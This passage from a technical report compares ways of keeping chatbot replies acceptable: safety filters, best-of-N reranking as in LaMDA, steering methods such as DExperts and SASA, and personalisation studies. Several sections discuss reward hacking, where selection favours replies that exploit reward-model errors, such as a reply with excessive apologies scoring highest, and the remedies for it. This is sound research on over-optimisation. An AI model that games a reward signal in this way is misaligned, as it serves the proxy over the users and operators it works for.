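| C, obscene | 20% | 0% | 0.16% |

Reranking makes A and D much rarer, whereas retrying made them more common. But reranking still shows the obscene reply about once in 600 messages, while the filter never shows it.

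*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for the probability that best-of-N shows a reply y. If no two replies have the same score, this probability is F^N − (F⁻)^N, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

They also prove that when the reward model picks the best of N candidates, its choice outscores a fresh sample from the generator at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample has a one in N + 1 chance of being the best of the whole group. The limit is 80% for 4 candidates and 94% for 16, so quadrupling the number of candidates raises it by 14 points.

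### LaMDA, one network that wrote and scored

Google's LaMDA, a family of conversational models, combined a filter with reranking. A single network, with 137 billion parameters in its largest version, generated the candidates and scored them (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022, *LaMDA*).

To train the model to score replies, the researchers paid crowdworkers to hold thousands of conversations with it and had other crowdworkers label its replies. In the quality set, five people judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and the reply received each label if at least three of them agreed. A sensible reply makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. A specific reply fits this conversation and few others, so "Me too" is not a specific answer to "I love Eurovision". An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention, or is witty or unexpected.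 In the safety set, three people checked each reply against a list of objectives, and the reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of them found no violation.

The researchers then wrote each label as a line of text containing the conversation, the reply, the name of the quality and a 1 or 0, and fine-tuned the network to predict the final digit. A new candidate's score for each quality is the probability the network assigns to the desired digit. Scoring takes little computation because the network has already processed the conversation and the reply while writing, and has to read only a few more tokens for each quality.

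LaMDA discarded every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and showed the winner. The researchers chose the weight of three because it worked well in practice. Sensibleness could not have been the only criterion, because it rewards blandness. A trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on it.

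Crowdworkers rated the resulting system, with these percentages of replies earning each label:

| System (137 billion parameters) | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0 | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| With safety filter, quality ranking and further training | 94.6 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 |
| Final version, which can also look up facts | 95.2 | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 |

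The safety test used 1,458 turns of conversation, including provocative ones. Unsafe replies fell from 12% to 5.4%, and then to 4.8% in the final version. Quality also rose, so the safety gain didn't come merely from duller replies. Without fine-tuning, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised safety only from 84.8% to 88.0%, while the full method brought even the 2-billion-parameter version to 93.8%.

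These figures don't measure the effect of reranking alone. The system in the first row already drew 16 candidates and picked one by its likelihood and length, so the comparison is partly between two ways of ranking. The researchers also used the new scores to select 800,000 clean turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and trained the generator on them. Some of the gain probably came from that training.

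Thoppilan and colleagues count some rudeness as a safety problem. For example, when a user asked LaMDA, which was playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, the version without fine-tuning refused to give its "vitals" and added, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." But they argue that politeness is distinct from safety and needs its own measurements, because in some cultures an overly formal reply makes users uncomfortable without harming them. They name their single safety score as a key limitation, because an operator can't give its parts different weights. The parcel company could use the same labelling format for its own qualities, such as "blames the customer" and "recommends another courier".

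### A cutoff or a weighted sum

LaMDA's safety score determines only whether a candidate is eligible, not how it ranks. An operator could instead add the safety score to the ranking sum with a weight w. This choice can change which reply the customer sees.

Suppose a customer asks a cinema's chatbot whether the late horror film is any good. The three candidates and their scores are invented:

| Candidate | Safety | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality sum |
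|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland: "Many people enjoy horror films." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| Lively: "Yes, if you like slow suspense. The ending is superb." | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 3.80 |
| Crude: "Hell yes. The bishop's death is worth the bloody ticket." | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.55 |

A safety cutoff of 0.8 removes the crude reply, and the lively one then ranks first on quality. With a weighted sum, where w is the weight on safety, the totals are 3.20 + 0.95w for the bland reply, 3.80 + 0.85w for the lively one and 4.55 + 0.60w for the crude one. The lively reply ranks first only when w is between 3 and 6. Below 3, the crude reply ranks first because its 0.75 lead over the lively one in quality exceeds its 0.25w deficit in safety. Above 6, the bland reply ranks first because its 0.1w lead over the lively one in safety exceeds its 0.6 deficit in quality.

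An operator who sets w to 2 because safety "matters twice as much" as being specific therefore gets swearing, and one who chooses 10 to be cautious gets a chatbot that never answers the question. Any cutoff between 0.60 and 0.85 selects the lively reply. These ranges depend on the scores, but in a sum, high quality can always make up for low safety, whereas a cutoff rejects any candidate that falls below it, however high its quality.

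There is still a good argument for the weighted sum. If the quality score measured a reply's value in pounds and the safety score were an accurate probability, the best candidate would have the highest value minus expected damage. That is a weighted sum in which w is the cost of an unacceptable reply. A cutoff also treats safety scores of 0.81 and 0.99 as equal, so it would choose a slightly more interesting reply with a 19% chance of offending over a duller one with a 1% chance.

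The scale of the quality score is often arbitrary, which affects a weighted sum and a strict cutoff differently. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive constant leaves the best-of-N choice unchanged, because only the order matters. When two models' scores are added, however, rescaling one of them can change the choice. If a new reward model's scores are twice as spread out as the old one's, the effective weight on safety halves even though nobody has changed the setting. Using a strict cutoff, then giving safety a small weight among the candidates that pass, avoids the worst failures of each design.

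*Detoxification for LLM* uses a pure weighted sum to choose among rewrites of toxic training text. It samples rewrites at several temperatures and ranks them by

λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

with λ between 0 and 1. An insult returned unchanged has a similarity of 1. If its toxicity is 0.9, and a clean rewrite has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.7, the unchanged insult wins whenever λ is below about 0.26. A cutoff on toxicity would remove it at any λ.

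### When every candidate is bad

Best-of-N can show an acceptable reply only if the sample contains one. If a share p of the generator's replies are bad, estimating the risk that all N candidates are bad as p^N can be wrong by a factor of many thousands.

Suppose 1% of prompts are difficult and get bad replies 90% of the time, while the other 99% get them 1% of the time. The overall share of bad replies is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.89%. Raising 0.0189 to the fourth power would put the chance that all four sampled replies are bad at about one in 8 million. But a difficult prompt produces four bad replies with probability 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Since 1% of prompts are difficult, the true rate is about 0.66%, or one prompt in 150.

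| Candidates per message | All-bad sets per million messages, predicted by p^N | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 2 | 357 | 8,199 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 6,561 |
| 16 | practically none | 1,853 |

Beirami and colleagues define the method for a fixed prompt, and the candidates are independent only under that condition. Across prompts they are correlated, because a prompt that draws one bad reply is likely to draw more. The overall chance that all N candidates are bad is therefore the average of p^N over prompts, where p is the chance that a single reply to a given prompt is bad. This is never lower than the average p raised to the power N, and the two are equal only if every prompt carries the same risk.

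Going from one candidate to four removes about two-thirds of the failures in this example. Going from four to 16 removes about 4,700 more per million messages but requires 12 million extra replies. Sampling more is an inefficient way to remove the remaining failures, because when all four candidates are bad, the prompt is almost certainly difficult, and a fifth candidate would be bad nine times in ten.

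When every candidate is bad, a reranker without a cutoff shows the least bad one. With a cutoff, the software can detect that no candidate passed and either rewrite one or send a fixed message. To estimate how often this will happen, an operator has to sample several replies to each of a few thousand real messages and count the messages whose replies are all bad. Sampling one reply per message gives only the average rate of bad replies, however many messages the operator tests.

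### How far the output moves

Researchers measure how strongly a method changes a generator's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-N, it is the average, over the replies the system shows, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A widely used formula puts it at

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 0.64 nats for 4 candidates and 1.84 for 16. Converted back from logarithms, the typical shown reply has become about 1.9 times as likely with N at 4, and 6.3 times with N at 16.

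The formula can be derived by ranking all possible replies from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N draws lands at point u with density N × u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of a reply at that point. The average logarithm of this factor is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of N draws, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives log N − (N − 1)/N.

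The calculation assumes that no single reply has a noticeable share of the probability. Earlier researchers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most double the better output's probability by showing it every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit as N increases.

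The parcel company is in a similar position because its generator writes B half the time. With four candidates, the true divergence is 0.49 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With 16, the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is close to exact for longer replies. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely reply. If no reply has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance, the error with four candidates is at most 0.0024 nats.

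A low divergence is reassuring because the system still behaves much like the original generator. But divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement, which depends on the reward model.

### Larger samples and the reward model's mistakes

Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that one is excellent, but also that one is a poor reply that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model has learned that people like apologies. Among four candidates, the highest-scoring reply may contain one apology. Among a thousand, one may apologise nine times without addressing the user's problem, and it could score highest. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

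Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model to provide the "true" score. The large model labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used a small model to choose the best of N replies and checked the chosen replies against the true score.

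The true score rose with N at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α describes how well the reward model guides selection at the start and β how quickly its mistakes take over. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers settled on this formula using samples of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with up to 60,000.

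With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives these results, in standard deviations of the true score:

| N | Divergence in nats | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, four candidates achieve almost two-thirds of the best possible gain, and 60,000 do hardly better than four.

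For the true score to fall, the reward model's errors must be larger or more systematic among extreme replies than among typical ones, so ordinary random error doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for higher scores still raises the true quality, though by less than the score. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality.

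Larger reward models and more training data both helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. An operator that labels a few hundred pairs of its own replies is therefore unlikely to train a useful reward model from them, but it can use them to test an existing one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

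√min(log M, K)

Raising K to select more strictly therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to tell the best candidates apart.

They tested the data part of the formula by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. For each reward model, they found the best N up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, though for the smallest reward model a curve in log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Taken at face value, the law implies steeply diminishing returns from data, with 500 times as many comparisons raising the limit by only about 40%.

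### Remedies for over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to choose N by testing and keep it small, though researchers disagree about how well this works. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N degrades once N passes a critical value, and that even with the best N it can fall short of what another method would achieve. Sriraman and Block, however, prove that a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

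Huang and colleagues measure the average true quality of the replies, while Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, which is how often the chosen reply is better than a fresh one. Sriraman and Block argue that people's preferences show only which of two replies is better, so the size of a quality score may mean little. For acceptability, however, size does matter. A win rate counts a slightly stiff reply and a racial slur as one loss each, but the slur could do the operator far more harm. An operator should therefore be cautious about relying on the win-rate result.

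Sriraman and Block also explain why N has to be limited. Best-of-N makes any reply at most N times as likely as before. If the reward model and the true standard disagree on a share ε of typical pairs of replies, they can disagree on up to N × ε of the comparisons involving chosen replies. With an ε of 1%, the limit is 4% for four candidates and 16% for 16. This is a worst case, and it is uninformative for a weaker reward model, since an ε of 25% already gives 100% with four candidates.

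Their remedy fixes the strength of selection separately from the sample size. An operator might choose a strength of 16, draw 64 candidates and show one at random from the top four. With 160 candidates, it would choose from the top ten. Drawing more candidates no longer favours ever more extreme scores, and the win rate doesn't decline. But the operator must generate 64 replies to get roughly what best-of-16 provides, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever N can be tuned.

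Huang and colleagues' own remedy accepts or rejects candidates at random in a way that limits how far the output can move from the generator's usual replies. Its performance does not decline as N grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this also holds back replies that are unusual because they are good. They instead subtract a penalty from each candidate's score:

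adjusted score = reward − λ × unfamiliarity

A small network measures how unfamiliar a reply is. It is trained to predict the reward model's internal activity on the generator's typical replies, so it predicts poorly on unusual ones, and the size of its error is used as the penalty.

They tested this on mathematics and reasoning problems, where right answers are easy to check, with up to 512 candidates.

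| Test | Reward model alone, best N and N = 512 | With penalty, best N and N = 512 | Penalty alone, best N and N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty almost eliminated the decline on school mathematics, the subject the researchers had trained the small network on. On the other two tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking reply. This suggests the reward model was a poor guide on those tests, so the experiment may overstate how much a penalty would help a good reward model.

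The method works only partly for manners. A penalty for unfamiliar replies would lower the rank of the candidate with nine apologies, but not of one that says "As I already told you" if the generator often writes that, because the reply would look typical. In a writing tool, the penalty would also favour clichés.

Another approach uses several reward models, on the reasoning that a reply that scores too high on one because of an error is less likely to do so on the others. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine reward models in a weighted pool and calibrate the weights to reduce reward hacking. They report better robustness with no loss of alignment performance. However, reward models trained on the same people's preferences may share errors, and reweighting cannot correct an error common to all of them.

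Most of these declines appear when an operator draws hundreds or thousands of candidates. For an operator that draws four or even 16, a consistent bias in the reward model is a bigger concern, because it affects the result even with only two candidates.

### Judges that penalise swearing

A language model can act as the auxiliary model if its prompt asks for a score and explains what to reward. In principle, an operator that doesn't mind swearing can say so in the prompt. An informal experiment from 2025 suggests that this only partly works.

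The experimenter had a language model add heavy swearing to encyclopedia-style answers while keeping the facts, then fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 2,000 of the results. A judge model rated the fine-tuned model's replies to general questions from 0 to 100 for how well they agreed with human values. The judge gave low scores to profane replies that the experimenter thought harmless. For example, it gave a 10 to an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed account of the Svalbard seed vault written for a bored user.

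The experimenter then switched to a different judge and told it to focus on substance and not to penalize profanity or an informal tone. The bias shrank, especially where swearing was the only difference, but it didn't disappear. Of the 75 replies that scored lowest under the new instructions, the experimenter considered 10 malicious, 2 selfish, and 63 neither.

The 84% figure comes from the lowest-scoring replies, where the judge's mistakes would be concentrated, so it doesn't measure the judge's overall error rate. Some of the 63 were also incoherent or insulted the user, which could justify a low score. One person did nearly all the checking, and relatives reviewed ten of the verdicts. The finding is still a useful warning, because the bias persisted despite an explicit instruction.

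A judge that gives swearing low scores is not a problem for the parcel company. In a tool for novelists, though, best-of-N would amplify the bias by picking the cleanest line of dialogue each time, even if the user had asked for a sergeant who swears. An operator can measure this bias by using the judge to score pairs of replies that differ only in a swear word, and can test for bias against a dialect in the same way.

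One possible cause is that reward models learn to represent crude language and real harm with the same features. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) broke the internal activity of a reward model trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how differently each responded to preferred and rejected replies. The top feature responded to harmful, explicit and discriminatory content alike. A reward model that relies on such a feature might not distinguish an explicit joke from a threat.

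That explanation is speculative. GPT-4o wrote the feature's description, and "explicit" may refer to sex or violence more than to swearing. By the researchers' formula, the feature was more active in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones, so it can't be a simple penalty for crude content. It may respond partly to refusals that name the harm they are refusing.

### Reward models with adjustable strictness

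Training normally fixes the standard a reward model applies, so an operator with a different standard needs a different reward model. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built one that reads a written policy along with the conversation and returns a score based on that policy (*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*).

Jiang and colleagues argue that existing guard models that take a policy as input give scores badly suited to comparing replies. Some score almost every reply close to 0 or 1, and others give scores that barely differ between replies. If a guard gives three of four candidates 0.99, a reranker has little basis for choosing among them. The new model is meant to produce graded scores that reflect how serious a violation is.

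To teach it this, the researchers had a language model list the kinds of violation in each category, such as violence, and sort them by severity. The language model then wrote a series of guidelines, the first banning only the worst kind, the next banning the worst two, and so on. Training presents the same conversation under a strict and a lenient guideline, aiming for the reply to score worse under the strict one.

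Language models don't always follow instructions, and some guidelines meant to be lenient turned out stricter than others. The researchers therefore tested each pair on real conversations and kept it only if they could be statistically confident that the stricter version would catch more than 95% of what the lenient one caught. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85 were in the intended order.

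An operator could build a similar series for swearing. The most lenient guideline would ban only slurs, the next would add strong obscenities, and the strictest would add mild words such as "bloody". The only swear words in the crude reply about the horror film are "hell" and "bloody", so it should score well under the first two guidelines and badly under the third. A company with both a help desk and a fiction tool could use one reward model for both and change only the text of the guideline.

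The model achieved an F1 score of 94.6 on CoSApien and 75.8 on DynaBench, two tests of how well a system follows policies that differ from case to case. The gap suggests that performance depends heavily on the kind of policy. Jiang and colleagues built the model mainly to train generators, and these scores measure how well it judges single replies, not how well it picks the best of four. Its training conversations came from datasets about harm, so an operator would have to check whether it can rank a curt reply below a courteous one when neither breaks an explicit rule.

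## Choosing between filtering and reranking

A system that retries after a rejection stops generating at the first candidate that passes the filter, while a reranker always generates a full set to compare. An operator has to decide whether that comparison is worth the computation on every message.

### Four designs on the same traffic

Suppose, as in the reranking example, that 1% of messages are hard and get bad replies 90% of the time, while the rest are easy and get them 1% of the time. Suppose also, for now, that the scorer is perfect, meaning it never rates a bad reply as acceptable and it ranks the acceptable ones correctly.

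| Design | Messages refused | Bad replies shown | Average draws per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, then a filter | 1.89% | none | 1 |
| Up to four draws, stopping at the first that passes | 0.66% | none | 1.03 |
| Best of 4 | none | 0.66% | 4 |
| Best of 4, then a filter | 0.66% | none | 4 |

As before, all four draws are bad for 0.66% of messages, and nearly all of those messages are hard. Retrying takes little computation because it makes extra draws only when needed. An easy message takes 1.01 draws on average, and a hard one takes 3.44.

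Retrying keeps bad text off the screen at least as well as reranking does, while generating about a quarter as many replies. Reranking's extra replies allow a choice among acceptable ones, whereas retrying shows the first acceptable reply, which is of average quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of four replies is about one standard deviation better than average. If half the variation in the scorer's ratings is noise, the reply it picks is about 0.73 standard deviations better.

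How much reranking helps depends on the product. Most acceptable answers to "Where is my parcel?" are about equally useful, so a parcel company would gain little from it. A novelist who asks for a line of dialogue may care a great deal about getting the best of four candidates.

The designs also differ in waiting time. A reranker can request its four candidates at once, so every customer waits for the slowest of them. With retries, 98% of customers wait for a single reply, but a few wait for four, one after another.

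### When the scorer makes mistakes

This comparison assumes that the scorer has the same error rates as the earlier filter, which missed 10% of bad replies and wrongly flagged 2% of good ones. It also assumes that the scorer's errors on different replies are independent and that the quality ranking is unrelated to acceptability. The last column counts each refusal as one unit of harm and each bad reply as 20.

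| Design | Messages refused | Bad replies shown | Harm per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, then a filter | 3.66% | 0.19% | 744 |
| Up to two draws with a filter | 0.74% | 0.26% | 604 |
| Up to four draws with a filter | 0.43% | 0.37% | 789 |
| Best of 4, preferring unflagged candidates | none | 0.81% | 1,612 |
| Best of 4, then a filter | 0.43% | 0.37% | 789 |

Going from one draw to four nearly doubles the amount of bad text that customers see. The first retry mostly helps with easy messages where the filter wrongly blocked a good reply. After two failures, eight in nine of the remaining messages are hard, and when a reply to a hard message passes the filter, it is bad almost half the time. With these numbers, the parcel company should retry once and, if that fails, send its fixed message.

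Retrying adds close to the most bad text when the filter's errors are independent. If the filter instead missed every bad reply to one hard message in ten and caught every bad reply to the rest, retrying would add almost no bad text. An operator can find out which case is closer to their own by drawing several replies to each hard message and checking whether the filter's misses cluster on particular messages.

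Another risk of reranking is that the reward model may score highest the replies that the filter misses. Best-of-4 with a filter would then do worse than retrying, while using four times the compute.

### The worst of 25 continuations

Much of the experimental evidence uses a test that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had language models continue the first halves. Perspective API scored the continuations, usually 25 per prompt, and two measures summarised the scores:

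- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

If one prompt's continuations have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and another's have scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and the toxicity probability is 50%. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual test, adds the average over all continuations, which here is 0.25.

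Gehman and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| Banning listed words during generation | 0.48 | 43% | 81% |
| Raising the scores of tokens common in clean text | 0.46 | 39% | 80% |
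| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM, which steers with a classifier | 0.32 | 17% | 49% |

The word ban hardly helped, consistent with the fact that a generator can be offensive in permitted words. PPLM looks best, but it took 14 seconds per continuation where plain GPT-2 took 0.2, so the researchers drew only 10 PPLM continuations per prompt. Drawing fewer continuations tends to lower the maximum toxicity found. A toxicity probability of 17% over 10 draws could be as high as 37% over 25, so the table doesn't show that PPLM beat further training.

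Both measures describe the worst of many draws, but a customer sees one reply. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% over 25 draws would mean that only 2.6% of individual continuations were toxic, though the figure is higher when risks are unequal. The measures suit a reranker even less, because it shows the best of its candidates.

The experiment also supports the division into easy and hard messages. For 327 of the 100,000 prompts, every model tested, with or without a method for reducing toxicity, wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

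### Seven methods compared at Delft

In July 2026, Diaconescu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared reranking with other ways of matching a model's output to individual users' tastes without retraining. They tested seven methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

The tastes came from PRISM, the collection of conversations in which people from many countries scored chatbots' replies. For each user and each of six categories, such as insult and profanity, the researchers computed

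sensitivity = Σ(d × t) / Σd

where t is a reply's toxicity score in that category and d is 1 minus the user's rating out of 100, expressed as a fraction. Suppose a user gives 10 out of 100 to a reply with an insult score of 0.4, and 90 to a reply with a score of 0.05. The user's sensitivity to insults is 0.365. With the ratings reversed it would be 0.085.

The reranker drew eight candidates and picked the one closest to a target derived from the user's profile. A user at the 90th percentile for sensitivity to insults got a target at the 10th percentile for insults. A user at the 20th percentile for sensitivity to profanity got a target at the 80th percentile for profanity, though this target was given less weight. This rule is questionable because a person who tolerates swearing doesn't necessarily want it.

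The researchers evaluated the methods by measuring how far the new reply's six scores were from those of the reply each user had rated highest for the same prompt. They used 200 prompts, from benign to provocative, and ran each method three times, for 600 records in all. The methods used one classifier for guidance, and the researchers scored the results with a different one, Perspective API.

| Method | Reduction in distance (± standard deviation over three runs) | Fitted to the individual? |
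|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction and examples | 47.4% ± 7.0 | Near chance |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 34.6% ± 0.9 | Yes |
| Classifier that rescores tokens | 33.6% ± 8.5 | Yes |
| Reranking, categories treated separately | 31.2% ± 3.9 | Yes |
| Contrasting a polite and a toxic prompt at each token | 28.9% ± 5.2 | Near chance |
| Reranking, allowing for correlated categories | 28.5% ± 3.9 | Yes |
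| Rewriting the user's prompt | 28.4% ± 8.6 | Near chance |

The prompt clearly did best, but results varied too much between runs to rank the other six. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers checked whether toxicity had fallen most in the categories each user was unusually sensitive to, and compared the result with that for a randomly chosen user's profile. On this test, the prompt mostly made replies milder for everybody, while reranking made smaller changes that better matched each user's sensitivities.

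Prompting also reduced general knowledge the most. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from the same project, reports that putting the safety examples in front of each question lowered Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 63.6% to 29.7%, when guessing would score 25%. Another small model, Qwen 2.5, fell only from 72.4% to 70.4%. The damage therefore depends on how a particular model reacts to irrelevant safety text, and an operator could avoid some of it by leaving the examples out when the question is plainly factual.

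Florea also tested a general instruction without the personalised examples. It produced a 41% reduction on Llama, compared with 51% for the full prompt, so most of the benefit did not depend on a profile. Rewriting the user's prompt was riskier. In one case the rewriting model turned a statement against gay marriage into one in favour of it, so the generator responded to the opposite opinion.

### Four rerankers that tied

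In another thesis from the project, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, Slanina (2026) examined whether a better scorer would make reranking more effective. Slanina gave four rerankers the same sets of eight candidates. Two were large language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the candidates along with the user's profile. The other two matched scores from a small toxicity classifier to the profile.

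All four reduced the distance to the preferred reply by 23% to 28%, and the differences were too small to show which was best. The language models took about 30 seconds and cost two to three US cents per decision. The classifier took less than a second and ran locally at no charge per call, so it is the clear choice for matching toxicity scores.

Reranking is a worse choice when the candidates differ in ways that matter more than toxicity. When asked how many stars are on the American flag, the generator produced eight inoffensive candidates, some of them wrong. The two classifier-based rerankers picked 51 and 13, while both language models picked 50. Sampling at a temperature high enough to get varied candidates had already lowered average accuracy on the knowledge test from 65.3% to 58.8%, and the classifier-based rerankers did not raise it again. An operator that reranks factual answers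 needs either a scorer that can identify correct answers or a lower temperature.

Drawing more candidates did not help either. As the set grew from two to eight, the best candidate available got much closer to the user's preferred reply, but the candidates the rerankers picked did not, because the scorer failed to identify the better ones.

Slanina's results give personalised reranking only mixed support. For the two classifier-based rerankers, replacing each user's profile with a random other user's hardly changed the average distance. For one of them, an average profile for everybody did better than the users' own. The profiles did affect which kinds of toxicity fell. The typical correlation between a user's sensitivities and the reductions in each category was 0.43 to 0.51 with the right profile, depending on the reranker, and about 0.2 with a random one. The reranker that did better with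 the average profile chose a reply that was more toxic than the user's preferred one, in a category to which that user was sensitive, 41.2% of the time with the right profile and 44.5% with a random one.

The user profiles are probably the main problem. A user's sensitivity score rises with the amount of toxic text they saw, regardless of what they thought of it. People in PRISM also rated replies for general quality, so toxicity explains little of their choices. The thesis *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026) reports that the typical difference in toxicity between the replies a user accepted and rejected was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of random variation between samples.

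The percentages in these studies represent similarly small changes. Slanina's 28% is a fall from 0.0198 to 0.0142, which few readers would notice in most replies. Some of the improvement may not be real. When a user asked the chatbot how many people it would kill, the classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.33 to the original reply, which said that killing even one human being is always wrong. The reranker chose "I love everything about humanity" instead, which scored 0.04 and counted as a better match.

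An operator could still personalise reranking by asking users directly whether they mind swearing, which would be easier and more reliable than inferring it from ratings of unrelated conversations.

### Steering the generator as it writes

Steering, the main alternative to both methods, also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Like a word ban, it changes the token scores at each step, but by an amount that depends on the text so far.

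Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models, one trained on toxic comments and one on inoffensive comments. At each step their software computes

new score = s + α × (s⁺ − s⁻)

where s is the generator's score for a token, s⁺ the inoffensive model's score, s⁻ the toxic model's, and α the strength of the steering. Return to the three tokens that could follow "I am", where "damn" had a probability of 1.3%. If the two small models agree about "sorry" and "afraid", but the toxic one scores "damn" 1.5 higher, then steering with α at 2 lowers the score of "damn" by 3 and its probability to 0.07%. In a sentence where both models expect the same word, its score doesn't change. This is how steering can spare the "cock" in "cockpit".

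On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts cut the toxicity probability of a larger version of GPT-2 from 52% to 13%, while further training on clean text reduced it only to 36%. But human judges comparing single continuations found DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, probably because most continuations were already harmless. Small models trained on as few as 650 toxic comments matched the best earlier method, so an operator could build a steering model for its own standard.

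Running three models for every token slows generation. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SASA, a method that avoids the extra models by using the generator's own internal representation of the text. SASA uses about two million labelled comments to calculate a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text within that representation. While the generator writes, SASA favours tokens that keep the text on the non-toxic side. After an angry message ending "I wish you", it reduced the probability of the word "die" from 3% to 0.3%. SASA added only about 7% to the running time of a model with 7 billion parameters.

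Ko and colleagues also tested SASA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that had led every early model to produce toxic text. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws fell from 89% to 17%, a large improvement on prompts where retrying and reranking fail. On the older Llama-2, they tried adding a word ban, which lowered expected maximum toxicity further, from 0.43 to 0.18. But the ban made the text much less natural, nearly tripling its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to another language model.

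Steering improves the candidates, so it combines well with the other methods. Suppose it lowered the share of bad replies to hard messages from 90% to 50%. The chance that four draws for a hard message are all bad would fall from 65.6% to 6.25%, and a perfect filter with up to four draws would refuse 0.06% of all messages instead of 0.66%.

Steering has its own problems. Coroi used a classifier to rescore the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, which roughly halved the generator's speed. Accuracy on the knowledge test changed by at most 0.7 points, a far better result than with Florea's prompt. But the steering also softened replies for users who had been content with the original ones, and it left no record of what the generator would otherwise have written. The greatest obstacle is that DExperts needs token probabilities and SASA needs the model's internal activity, so an operator that rents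 one of the strongest models generally can't use either.

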